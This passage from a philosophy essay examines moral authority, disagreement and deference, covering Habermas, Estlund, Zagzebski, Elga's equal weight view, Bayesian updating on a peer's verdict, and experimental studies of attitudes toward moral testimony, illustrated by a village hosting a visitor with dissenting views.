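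Darwall accepts the general shape of Scanlon's theory but disputes its foundation. In *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) argues that Scanlon appeals to the value that relations of mutual respect have for us, which is the wrong kind of reason for a moral obligation. It may show that we would be better off respecting each other, but not that anyone has the authority to demand that respect. Darwall would base the theory on persons' equal authority to make claims. Even then, a principle has to be one that people could reasonably be expected to accept, so the visitor could not defeat it merely by refusing to accept it.

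### Habermas and real conversation

Anyone can apply Kant's test or Scanlon's alone. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that doing so was a serious mistake, and his theory gives what people actually say a larger role than either of the others does. Its main principle, (D), as given in Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, is that a norm can claim validity only if it could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse.

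"Discourse" here means an exchange of reasons that aims at agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of its rules. Everyone who can speak and act may take part. They may introduce or question any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Participants must also mean what they say and be ready to justify it.

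Habermas wants a real conversation because people are not good enough at imagining each other. Kant assumed that each of us can put himself in everyone else's situation, but Habermas thinks this works only if people have fairly similar lives and interests. Suppose that the healthy adults of the hosts' village meet to decide how to look after the frail. They conscientiously imagine what frail people want, and agree on warm rooms, regular meals and somebody always at hand. When they invite the frail to the next meeting, one woman says that she would rather stay in her own cold house and fall over now and then. A man says that he most dreads his daughter giving up her trade for him. The healthy adults had been impartial, but they had partly invented the needs they were considering.

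So each person has to say "yes" or "no" for herself. Habermas even holds that agreement reached in a good discussion helps to make a moral norm valid, or worthy of recognition, whereas agreement about a factual claim is only a sign that the claim is true. This comes closer than anything in Kant or Scanlon to the view that persons settle moral questions by what they say.

However, not every "yes" or "no" counts. Habermas says the agreement must rest on reasons that convince the participants, and is not a contract that each accepts for his own advantage. If the frail agree to the plan for fear of losing their supper, their agreement doesn't validate it. If the visitor says "no" and won't say why, she hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the plan. The principle also concerns what people *could* accept in discourse. His 1983 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes,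 referred to norms that "meet (or could meet)" with everyone's approval, and the later versions keep only the "could".

The encyclopedia also reports an objection by Christopher McMahon, who distinguishes two ways of understanding Habermas's demand for dialogue. In the weak sense, each person judges independently whether a norm serves everyone's interests, and the judgements turn out to agree. In the strong sense, the participants make a single joint judgement. McMahon thinks Habermas intends the strong sense and that it is incoherent. Each participant would have to wait for the others before making up her mind, so nobody would have any reason to judge from her own perspective. A norm would also stop being valid as soon as somebody departed from it, so nobody could criticise her for violating it, and the visitor could abolish the prohibition on killing parents simply by dissenting from it.

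Habermas needs to idealise the conversation to avoid giving her this power, but each idealisation leaves less for the actual participants to decide. He already has to let people speak for others who can't be there, since some norms affect people not yet born. The encyclopedia describes a criticism that his dialogue then hardly differs from one person thinking hard about everybody's point of view.

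This criticism goes too far if it is meant to show that the conversation is unnecessary. The woman in the cold house corrected a mistake that her neighbours hadn't corrected despite thinking hard. She had authority over whether to move, and she knew something about her own life that they didn't. Her case supports a duty to ask her and listen, but it doesn't show that what she says makes the village's norms valid or invalid.

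### Votes and experts

In an election, people's actual opinions count in a way that they don't under any of these theories. When a town votes on whether to pay for a home for the frail, a careless vote counts as much as a careful one, and nobody checks whether a voter's reasons are good or whether she could reasonably reject the proposal before counting her vote.

If the town votes six hundred to four hundred against the home, it has settled what the town will do. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes the claim that such a decision is *legitimate*, meaning the town may issue and enforce it, from the claim that it has *authority*, meaning it creates duties for the citizens. Either way, the four hundred can go on thinking the decision was heartless. They might have a duty not to take the money from the town's safe and build the home anyway, but they have no duty to change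 their minds about whether the town should have built it.

Giving more votes to the people who know most might seem likely to produce better decisions. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls a regime in which those who know best rule an "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for it, which is that political questions have true answers, that a small elite knows them, and that if so, the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only a few people know them. The political philosopher David Estlund instead disputes that knowing the answers would entitle the elite to rule.

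In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. It doesn't follow that those people have authority over the rest, and he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published as Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he says the argument lacks a premise connecting expertise to authority. He also thinks a claim to expertise can justify political power only if it is generally acceptable, and reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates are the ones who know best.

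Caplan replied that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006). He said that his question was not rhetorical and that there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" doesn't make anyone a legitimate boss. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that the appeal to general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

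Caplan has a point that the six hundred can't justify their authority just by counting themselves, and Estlund needs to explain why equal votes are a fair way to decide. But a weakness in the case for majority rule doesn't repair the argument for epistocracy. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan describes a more modest proposal, defended by Jason Brennan, that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. This avoids claiming that expertise is enough to entitle anyone to rule, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as irrational, and those who failed the test could ask what gave that person the right to decide.

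Raz offers a premise that might fill the gap. His "normal justification thesis", as *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) describes it, is that the normal way to justify someone's authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons you already have if you treated their directives as authoritative. On this view, someone's knowing better could help to give them authority over you. Darwall objects that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason, and Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, reports Darwall's complaint that Raz doesn't separate expertise clearly enough from legitimate authority.

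Darwall seems right about ordinary advice. Suppose a woman would treat her ageing parents better if she always did what her sensible sister told her. If her sister tells her to visit them on Saturday and she goes on Sunday instead, she may owe her parents an apology, but she doesn't owe her sister one.

Raz's thesis is more plausible in a lifeboat where only one passenger can sail. She seems entitled to tell the others when to pull on a rope, in large part because of her skill. But it also matters that the others are in danger, that they can't all steer at once, and that there is no time for discussion. Back on shore, she knows just as much about sailing, but she is no longer entitled to tell them what to do.

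## Is the fact that someone holds a moral view evidence that it is true?

The passengers in the lifeboat could judge their sailor's skill by whether the boat got home, but there is no such simple test of who is good at telling right from wrong. Some philosophers still argue that the hosts should give the visitor's moral views some weight before they know anything about her record. Their argument starts from how the hosts treat their own views.

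### From trusting oneself to trusting others

The neighbour is sure that it would be wrong to kill the old man. If asked how he knows that his moral judgement is any good, he can mention quarrels he has settled fairly and shabby bargains he has refused, but he needs moral judgement to count these as successes. Zagzebski (2014), summarising her 2012 book in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that everyone is in this position with all their faculties. Our only test of a belief is whether it survives further conscientious reflection, which uses those same faculties. So people have to trust their faculties without independent proof, and she thinks it is rational to do so.

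Consistency then requires the neighbour to treat like cases alike, and the visitor's faculties are of the same general kind as his. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Epistemic Authority* quotes Zagzebski's conclusion that trusting oneself commits one to "a presumption in favor of the belief of any other person." The fact that the visitor believes something therefore gives the neighbour some reason to believe it, and a stronger one if she has thought conscientiously. Other considerations can defeat this reason, perhaps easily. But he may not demand that she first prove herself reliable when he has never demanded this of himself. Zagzebski calls that attitude epistemic egoism and, in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013), considers it as indefensible as ethical egoism.

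Richard Foley had given a more cautious version in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001). He relies on the broad similarities in people's intellectual faculties and surroundings across times and cultures. He admits that someone could trust only himself without contradiction, but thinks that people who know how much they have in common will find this extremely hard to keep up. He also thinks that someone who already holds a conflicting opinion no longer has this reason to trust a stranger's, unless he has grounds to think the stranger is better placed to judge. So if the neighbour has never thought about whether it is wrong to name a child after a living relative, and the visitor tells him that it is, he has a little reason to believe her. Her opinion alone gives him no reason to believe her about killing frail parents, because he has already made up his mind about that.

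The third version comes from Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Gibbard denies that moral judgements state facts. He thinks that someone who makes such a judgement expresses a state of mind, roughly the acceptance of certain norms (Sinnott-Armstrong 1993, *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*). The question for him is therefore whose judgements should influence the norms one accepts. Nobody can work out how to live without giving some authority to his own judgements, including past ones he has not re-examined. But parents, friends and opponents shaped those judgements. Anyone who trusts those judgements must think that this influence was on the whole good for him, so he can't consistently refuse all further influence from other people.

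This trust need not extend to everybody. A group may limit it to its own members if it has an account of what makes someone a good judge and outsiders do not fit it, for instance because they have never had to care for anyone. It is more troubling when a group ignores outsiders simply because they are outsiders, which Gibbard calls parochial. This may involve no contradiction, but it fits badly with what people claim when they condemn something. Sinnott-Armstrong illustrates Gibbard's view with a man who won't drink alcohol but doesn't think that others must accept his rule, so he can be indifferent to people who drink. The hosts, however, think that the visitor must also accept that killing the old man is wrong. If they claim that their judgement binds her, but their only reason for thinking hers is worse is that she isn't from the village, she has good reason to complain.

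All three versions move from trusting oneself to trusting others, and some philosophers reject that move. Papulis (2014), in *From Self-Trust to Other-Trust*, argues that the charge of inconsistency applies only if people trust themselves for reasons. If the neighbour trusts his judgement because it is careful, he should trust other careful people. But he may trust it only because he can't think without it, in which case consistency doesn't require him to trust the visitor's judgement, which he can think without. *Epistemic trust in oneself and others* goes further and denies any rational presumption that other people are trustworthy. People have to learn by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances.

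These objections make it doubtful that ignoring strangers is inconsistent. They are weaker against the claim that a person's own history should make him hesitate to ignore them. The people who taught the neighbour right from wrong were no cleverer than the visitor. If he thinks they made him a decent judge, he already believes that an ordinary upbringing can produce decent judges, and he needs a reason to think the visitor's didn't. But he also knows of the inquisitor, whose upbringing taught him to burn heretics. How far the neighbour should trust the visitor depends on how likely someone like her is to be right.

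### How far one verdict should move someone

A less dreadful question concerns a daughter who has sold her dying father's farm to pay his debts and lets him believe he still owns it. The neighbour is 70 per cent confident that this deception is wrong. The visitor says it isn't. Let *r* be the probability that the visitor answers such questions correctly, and assume it is the same whether the right answer is "wrong" or "not wrong".

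To see what her verdict should do to his confidence, imagine a hundred cases like this one and suppose that his confidence is well placed, so that the act is wrong in 70 of them. If *r* is 0.6, she will mistakenly say "not wrong" in 28 of those 70 cases, and correctly say it in 18 of the other 30. That makes 46 cases in which she says "not wrong", and in 28 of them the act is wrong. Since 28 out of 46 is about 61 per cent, his confidence should fall from 70 to 61 per cent. The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is:

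> new confidence = 0.7 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [0.7 × (1 − *r*) + 0.3 × *r*]

| Her reliability, *r* | "Not wrong" when the act is wrong (of 70) | "Not wrong" when it isn't (of 30) | His new confidence that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49 | 9 | about 84% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 28 | 18 | about 61% |
| 0.7 | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 24 | about 37% |

If her probability of being right is 0.5, her verdict is no more informative than a coin toss, and he should ignore it. If it is 0.7, she is as likely to be right as he is, and their opposing opinions cancel out. If it is below 0.5, her disagreement should make him *more* confident, just as a bad review can be a reason to see a film when the critic's taste is consistently poor.

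The fact that the visitor is a person doesn't determine which row she belongs in, since someone with an *r* of 0.3 can be a person too. She may also belong in different rows for different questions. Elga (2007) points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* that one can regard a friend as an equal at arithmetic but not in disputes about euthanasia.

In these terms, the argument from self-trust would mean that a stranger's *r* starts a little above 0.5. Zagzebski would resist this translation, because she thinks that trust in oneself and in others supplies first-person reasons for belief, which nobody can simply add to the evidence. But even on her view, the neighbour has to decide how much weight to give the visitor's opinion relative to his own, and he can hardly do that without some idea of how often the visitor is right.

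The calculation also assumes that the visitor is as good at recognising permissible acts as wrong ones. A man who calls everything permissible will often be right, since most of what people do is harmless, but his verdict on the daughter gives the neighbour no evidence, because he would have said the same whatever the daughter had done. The strength of the visitor's evidence depends on how much likelier she is to say "not wrong" when that is true than when it is false. Her opinion should also change the neighbour's confidence only if he hasn't already taken it into account. If his confidence is at 70 per cent only because she persuaded him to lower it from 80 yesterday, he shouldn't lower it again when she repeats herself today.

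The hosts start with a very different level of confidence about the killing of the old man. Suppose they are 99 per cent confident that it would be wrong. If the visitor's *r* is 0.6, her verdict should lower their confidence to about 98.5 per cent, and if it is 0.8, to about 96. She would have to be right ninety-nine times in a hundred to lower it to 50. So they could think her a good judge in general and still barely change their view. But the calculation takes their initial 99 per cent for granted, and she will say that they are not entitled to it.

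### When many people agree

She might add that everybody at home agrees with her. Suppose three people judge whether an act is wrong, each is right with probability 0.6, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. So the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any of them alone. With ninety-nine such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. This effect is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century. It also works in reverse: if each of the three is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

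Elga accepts that if ninety-nine people have independently reached the opposite conclusion to someone who considers them as good at judging the question as he is, their opinions should swamp his own, however carefully he has thought about it. This is obvious in arithmetic. Elga finds it a little odd for other questions, but thinks that people should learn to live with the oddness.

Shared upbringing weakens the effect because it leads people to make the same mistakes. Suppose the three judges had the same teacher, who was right 60 per cent of the time. On half the questions they repeat what he taught them, and on the rest they think for themselves. Their majority is then right 62.4 per cent of the time. If they repeat him on every question, their majority is right 60 per cent of the time, and asking the second and third judges adds nothing.

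So a million of the visitor's compatriots, all brought up to believe that they must kill their frail parents, may provide hardly more evidence than one of them. The same applies to the agreement in the hosts' own village. The view of the woman from the visitor's country who thinks the killings there are wrong deserves more attention than either group's, since her upbringing doesn't explain it. If one of the hosts came to agree with the visitor after years of nursing his mother, his view would deserve similar attention.

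### How to rate a moral judge

An arithmetic teacher can measure a pupil's ability by marking a test against the correct answers. If the hosts test the visitor's moral judgment this way, they have to mark her answers against their own, and she can reasonably object that they are using the disputed views to decide who is the better judge.

David Christensen has tried to rule this out by requiring people to assess the possible explanations of a disagreement without relying on their views about the disputed issue. The neighbour cannot argue that the visitor is a bad judge because she fails to see that killing the old man is wrong, but he can ask whether she is tired, has ever lived with a frail person, or has anything to gain. Suppose he learns that she killed her own father ten years ago. She could hardly bear to think of it as murder, which is a reason to distrust her judgment whoever is right.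 But the neighbour nursed his mother for eight years and would hate to think that he had been neglecting his duty all that time, so if he applies the test honestly, he has a reason to distrust his own judgment too.

Elga gives an argument for this kind of even-handedness. Two friends who consider each other equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish. One becomes confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that he was right, and that they disagreed in this way at a hundred races. He could then conclude that he had been right about seventy times and must be the better judge, without either of them ever learning the results. Elga calls this absurd, even if he really is the better judge. Elga's equal weight view is that someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer, meaning a person he has reason to think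 equally likely to be right on the question, should not think himself more likely to be right than the peer.

Giving equal weight to the views of equally capable people looks unworkable in ethics. Most people have friends who are as thoughtful and well informed as they are but disagree with them about politics, religion or the treatment of animals. If they had to give these friends' views as much weight as their own, they could hold hardly any convictions.

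Elga replies that people seldom regard such friends as peers on the disputed question. His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth is to be right about it. She still remembers their talks about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. She thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She can think Beth clever, honest and well informed without counting her as a peer on this question. If Beth has been wrong often enough on related matters, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident, as in the top row of the table.

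One might object that Ann has no right to assume her own answers to those other questions, and that she should treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement and set it all aside before asking how good a judge Beth is. Elga thinks she would then have nothing left to answer with. Someone can set aside what he has read in the tabloids and still have an opinion of Jennifer Lopez, but not if he sets aside his belief that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and etiquette, but which abilities make someone good at ethics is itself an ethical question, and Ann has set her ethical opinions aside. So she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, and the equal weight view does not determine how she should respond to the larger disagreement.

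To apply this to the visitor, the hosts would have to ask her whether she would kill a frail stranger, whether it matters to her that the old man wants to live, and whether a mother may kill a child who will never be able to work. They already agree with her about keeping promises and apologising. If she answers that killing strangers and children is murder, and that a parent's wishes count in everything except this, then she shares most of the hosts' outlook, and on Elga's view they would have to give her dissent significant weight. If instead she thinks that nobody's wish to live matters once they can't work, the hosts will conclude that she is wrong about the whole subject and may discount her opinion entirely, which means that the more terrible her views are, the less weight they have to give her disagreement.

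That result is easier to accept than it sounds, because someone who is wrong about all the related questions probably is a poor guide. But the visitor can judge the hosts in the same way and dismiss them with equal confidence. Elga's method also leads people to defer most to those who think as they do. People with the same background tend to make the same mistakes, as the three judges with one teacher showed, so the advisers the hosts would rate most highly are often the ones who can add least to what they already believe. Elga does say that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He is concerned only with how much weight to give the bare fact of disagreement.

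The hosts may feel that they needn't question themselves like this, because the visitor's opinion is simply mad. Elga discusses a case of Christensen's that seems to support them. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend is surely entitled to favour her own answer. Elga explains that, before dinner, she would have said that an answer that struck her as insane was probably a mistake. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and past disputes of this sort have gone either way about equally often, she should think them equally likely to be right. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends equal weight but finds both Elga's and Christensen's treatments of such cases unsatisfactory. Elga's explanation gives the hosts little help, because the visitor also thinks it mad to keep a parent alive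 through years of decline, and the two sides have no earlier disputes that have been independently settled.

### Doing without a neutral test

Kieran Setiya, in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), rejects the demand that people judge each other's reliability independently of the moral question at issue. He thinks the facts of a case can justify a moral belief even when apparently well-qualified people reject it, and that one may treat their mistake as evidence that they are unreliable. The neighbour could then reason that the old man wants to live, that killing him would therefore be wrong, and that somebody who can't see this is a bad judge of such things. He would be favouring his own view because the evidence supports it.

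The visitor could reason the same way and conclude that the neighbour is the bad judge. Setiya can answer that she would be starting from a falsehood, so the two are not in the same position. This is plausible as an account of who is justified. A person who sees that slavery is wrong shouldn't have to become unsure of it because he finds himself among intelligent slave owners. But it doesn't tell the neighbour whether he sees clearly or only thinks he does, and the same advice would have reassured the inquisitor. Elga's horse-race argument also counts against Setiya's advice, since anyone who follows it can come to think himself the better judge merely by disagreeing often enough.

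Katia Vavova keeps the demand for independence but thinks that philosophers have misread it. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014), she distinguishes having good independent reason to think that one is mistaken from having no independent reason to think that one is reliable. Only the first requires a change of mind. If the second did too, everyone would have to give up all their beliefs, because nobody can vouch for all their faculties without using some of them, which is where the argument from self-trust began. When two people disagree about nearly all of ethics and set all of it aside, neither has any grounds left for thinking the other a good moral judge, so the disagreement gives neither of them a reason to think they are mistaken. When they agree about most things, they do have such grounds, and an isolated disagreement should worry them.

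Her conclusion is close to Elga's, but she gives the hosts a better reason for it. They can say that, on matters of life and death, they and the visitor share no standard by which the visitor's judgement looks good, so the visitor's disagreement alone is not yet a reason to doubt themselves. They needn't claim to have tested her judgement and found it poor. But they also can't count her disagreement as evidence for their own view, since they haven't shown by any independent test that her judgement is worse than chance.

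Some philosophers who work on disagreement reject equal weight altogether. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that this is awkward for those who accept it, because if they regard these critics as peers, their own view requires them to become less confident in it. This is a problem for equal weight as a rule for every disagreement, but it doesn't affect the smaller claim that the opinion of someone who is usually right about a kind of question is evidence about the next question of that kind.

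The visitor may well be such a person on other matters. Suppose she stays for a year and the hosts often ask her advice about quarrels in the village. She notices when someone is being unfair, and several times the hosts come round to her view after first resisting it. They use their own moral judgement to decide that she was right, but they had that judgement before each quarrel and would have relied on it anyway. She then remarks that a family is wrong to leave all the nursing to the youngest daughter, an arrangement the hosts had thought was probably all right. Her remark should weaken their confidence much more than anything she has said about killing the old man.

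## May one adopt a moral view on another's word?

Instead of only becoming less sure that the youngest daughter should do all the nursing, the hosts could adopt the visitor's view just because she holds it, without seeing why it is true. Philosophers call this *moral deference*, and many think something is wrong with it even when the adviser is reliable.

Suppose a stranger on a railway platform tells you that the next train leaves at ten past four, and you believe her. She then tells you that eating meat is wrong, but gives no reasons. Most people will find it odd if you believe that too and never eat meat again. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, has a similar case. A friend tells a holidaymaker on his way to a boxing match which street the stadium is on, and then that it is morally wrong to watch boxing. He believes her both times and goes back to his hotel instead of watching the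 match.

The stranger may know more about farms than you do. If you trust her verdict because of what she saw while working in a slaughterhouse, few people will object. In a 2009 paper, Sarah McGrath calls this *impure* deference. In *pure* deference, both people have the same non-moral facts, and one adopts the other's moral verdict on her word. Fletcher borrows an example from McGrath in which someone has thought carefully about the death penalty, knows every relevant fact that her friend knows, and either thinks it permissible or can't decide. She then judges that it is not permissible, solely because her friend says so.

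Pure deference is less common than it seems. Philip Nickel describes a man whose addicted friend asks him for a loan to pay the rent. The man can't decide, so he asks his mother, who says he should lend the money only once the friend gets his life together. Fletcher sees nothing wrong with taking her advice, because the son probably shares her values and can treat her answer as evidence about how the loan would affect his friend.

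McGrath thinks the oddness of pure deference is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and asking those people should be as ordinary as asking a chemist about chemistry. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on, or people may have reasons not to rely on testimony even if it can. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, holds that testimony can do in ethics what it does elsewhere, and claims that all the main theories of testimony support this view. Most of the recent debate is about what a person who defers might lack even if his new belief is true and well supported.

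### What a person who defers might lack

Alison Hills's own answer is moral understanding. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, lists six abilities that, in her 2009 account, it takes to grasp why something is wrong. Suppose the visitor is right about the nursing, and the reason is that the daughter carries a burden her brothers could share. A host who fully understands this can:

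1. follow someone else's explanation of why the arrangement is wrong;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude that the arrangement is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that the brothers could share the burden;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar fact, say about a farm where one son does all the ploughing;
5. give the right reason if he learns only that the nursing arrangement is wrong;
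6. give the right reason if he learns only that the ploughing arrangement is wrong.

A host who has only the visitor's word may be unable to do most of these things. Hills thinks that even believing the correct reason on the visitor's word would not be enough, since he could repeat it without understanding it. Hills values understanding partly because it makes people better judges and partly because they need it to act for the right reasons. If the host persuades the brothers to take their turns only because the visitor said they should, he does the right thing but not for the right reason, which is what the nursing is doing to their sister.

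Robert Howell raises an objection about character in a 2014 paper that imagines an app called Google Morals. As Fritz explains it, Howell thinks a virtue joins how someone acts, feels and believes. A person who has to ask whether suffering is bad must already lack the usual feelings about it. Even a decent person who defers gets a belief that has little connection with the rest of his outlook. The host may now believe that the nursing arrangement is unfair and yet feel nothing for the daughter. He may also keep sending his youngest child to fetch all the water without noticing any conflict.

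Others appeal to autonomy, the idea that adults should make up their own minds about right and wrong. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this ideal in the way people bring up children. When a child hits another, adults forbid it and also ask her how she would feel if someone hit her. If she later picks up a moral idea from her classmates without thinking about it, her parents may be disappointed even if the idea is right.

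### Why someone might defer anyway

Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that many of the troubling examples involve people whose moral judgment was already poor before they asked anyone. Someone who needs to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong is morally ignorant, just as someone who needs to be told that two and two make four is bad at arithmetic. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account of it is too narrow. On either account, a host who can't judge the ploughing case lacks something valuable, but he lacked it before he asked the visitor about the nursing.

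David Enoch's 2014 paper defends deference by pointing to the people whom a mistake would harm. He imagines that emotion easily sways his judgement about war and that a colleague's judgement is more careful. They have often disagreed about whether some military action was permissible, and over time he has come to agree with her. If he relies on his own judgement about the next war, he runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust one than if he defers to her. Knutzen finds this argument especially compelling and says that refusing to defer in such a case can be reckless. It can also be reckless for the hosts in the village to insist on working out the nursing question for themselves, because they may take two years and the daughter will be doing the nursing all that time.

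Sreenivasan (2015), in *A plea for moral deference*, makes the boldest case, denying there is any good objection to deferring when you don't know what is right and your adviser does. His example is a poor cousin from the country who asks to stay for a few days while he interviews for a job. The host has a small flat and a baby. He could put the cousin on the floor, pay for a hotel he can't easily afford, or ask a friend with more room. He has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, who he knows is a model of generosity. She says the friend's couch would be perfectly good, and he believes her without seeing why.

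Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if the host understood. But suppose the host has tried and can't. His only options are to believe Gina or to remain ignorant, and neither will give him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to refuse her advice. If he could have worked out the answer and didn't bother, he deserves criticism for not thinking, rather than for believing Gina. Given that he wasn't going to think, believing her was still much better than doing nothing.

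This argument seems right about people who have run out of other options, but it is less convincing about those who haven't, because having a trusted adviser often stops people from thinking for themselves. A man who knows that Gina will answer may never try to work anything out himself, and one can reasonably object to that habit even if each act of deferring is better than staying ignorant.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Hills allows that it may sometimes be better to trust others, and Howell allows that deferring may almost always be right when finding out for oneself would be very burdensome. Knutzen adds that *keeping* a moral belief on someone's word is usually worse than acquiring it that way. If you tell him about the mating habits of arctic foxes, he can go on citing you for twenty years, but something has gone wrong if your word is still his only reason, twenty years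 later, for believing that hunting them to extinction is wrong. So the hosts could tell the brothers to start helping tomorrow, and still owe it to themselves and the family to find out why they should.

### Whose job is moral thinking?

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, accepts that pure moral deference needs justification, while relying on others about non-moral questions normally doesn't. For example, you don't need to justify letting a friend work out the tip, even when you could easily do it yourself. But she argues that the usual explanations of this difference fail, because they would also count against relying on one's own unexplained reactions.

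Philosophers have struggled to explain why it seems permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a man into its path to save the five. People who judge these cases but cannot explain the difference lack understanding, yet few philosophers object to their judging this way. Enoch suggests that people also want moral judgements to come with suitable feelings. Fileva replies that someone can properly judge a distant calamity terrible without being distraught. She grants that a perfectly virtuous person would not defer, but says the same of trusting a gut feeling, which nobody calls improper. As for autonomy, a person who defers still chooses whom to trust.

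Fileva's own explanation is that people in Western societies share a commitment to what she calls collective moral governance. They expect every adult without a serious cognitive impairment to help the community find out what is right, by contributing intuitions as well as arguments, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They don't expect this in physics, because nobody thinks that asking everyone would improve it. So someone who says "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is" sounds as if they are failing to do their share. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the soldier Bates says that if the king's cause is wrong, his men's obedience clears them of the crime. Fileva thinks Bates is also failing to do his share, although he declines to have any view of the war rather than deferring to the king's moral judgement.

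Her account fits the fact that people who merely repeat someone else's judgement add no evidence of their own. But it explains what is wrong with a habit of deferring better than what is wrong with a single case. A host who defers about the nursing, says openly that he is relying on the visitor, and thinks hard about other matters does little damage to the common effort.

Fileva also admits that other communities divide the work differently, with some religious believers looking to a holy book or a religious leader, and some traditional societies to their elders. She argues that her own community's practice is better because pressing adults to defer may offend their dignity, and because a supposedly wise authority may be selfish or not wise enough. She thinks a community is also more likely to find the truth by consulting everybody. That depends on how good people's judgement is. If most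 people share a prejudice about a question, one careful outsider may judge it better than the whole community.

### What people think of someone who defers

Experimental evidence suggests that people outside philosophy react differently to someone who defers on a moral question than to someone who thinks it through. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested Andreas Mogensen's proposed explanation that people who defer seem not to be true to themselves. Brick recruited 451 people in the United States and gave each of them one of two stories adapted from Hills. In both, Eleanor enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral issues, hears from a reliable friend that it is wrong, and becomes a vegetarian. In one she takes her friend's word for it, and in the other she thinks the matter through herself. On a five-point scale from very negative to very positive,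 participants' feelings about her averaged 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she didn't.

A second experiment, with 893 participants who passed a comprehension check, added a pair of stories in which Eleanor's friend tells her that meat cooks best on a searing pan. Participants now used seven-point scales, with 4 as neutral.

| What Eleanor does | Average feeling about her | Average agreement that she is true to herself |
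|---|---|---|
| Defers about whether eating meat is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Thinks for herself about whether it is wrong | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Defers about how to cook meat | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Looks into how to cook it herself | 4.94 | 5.60 |

Deferring about cooking made no difference to how participants felt about Eleanor, but they felt less warmly about her when she deferred on a moral question. An analysis that controlled for participants' own views about meat suggested that this was partly because she seemed untrue to herself.

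The difference is real but mild. An average of 4.11 is slightly above neutral, so participants mostly did not condemn Eleanor for deferring. The wording of the stories may also have exaggerated the difference. The moral story says that she asked her friend "rather than thinking further", which makes her sound lazy, and the cooking story does not. Brick warns that the experiments used few scenarios and that it is unclear what participants meant by being true to oneself. They may have suspected Eleanor of posing as a vegetarian to please her friend. It would be reasonable to dislike that, but it is no objection to deferring out of a wish to avoid doing wrong.

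An earlier study by James Andow, which Brick summarises, found that people are less willing to call a moral belief knowledge if it comes from testimony than if it comes from first-hand experience, but make no such distinction for descriptive beliefs. There were some signs that this was because they expect more disagreement and deception about morality. If so, their reluctance comes partly from the difficulty of knowing whom to trust.

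### How to recognise someone worth deferring to

Sreenivasan stipulates that his host knows Gina is a reliable judge of generosity. In real life, somebody has to find this out, a difficulty Michael Cholbi called the credentials problem in a 2007 paper. People can check whether an adviser gets the right answers only if they already know those answers, in which case they don't need her. Patients without medical knowledge can still judge a doctor by whether those who follow the doctor's advice get better, but there is no similar way to see whether those who followed Gina's advice were generous.

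The problem would be hopeless for someone who knew nothing about ethics, but most people know a fair amount. A man who can't decide what to do about his cousin can still judge how Gina has handled easier cases. People can also recognise a good answer they couldn't have found themselves, as with crossword clues. This is roughly how Enoch came to trust his colleague, and how the hosts came to trust the visitor when they came round to her advice.

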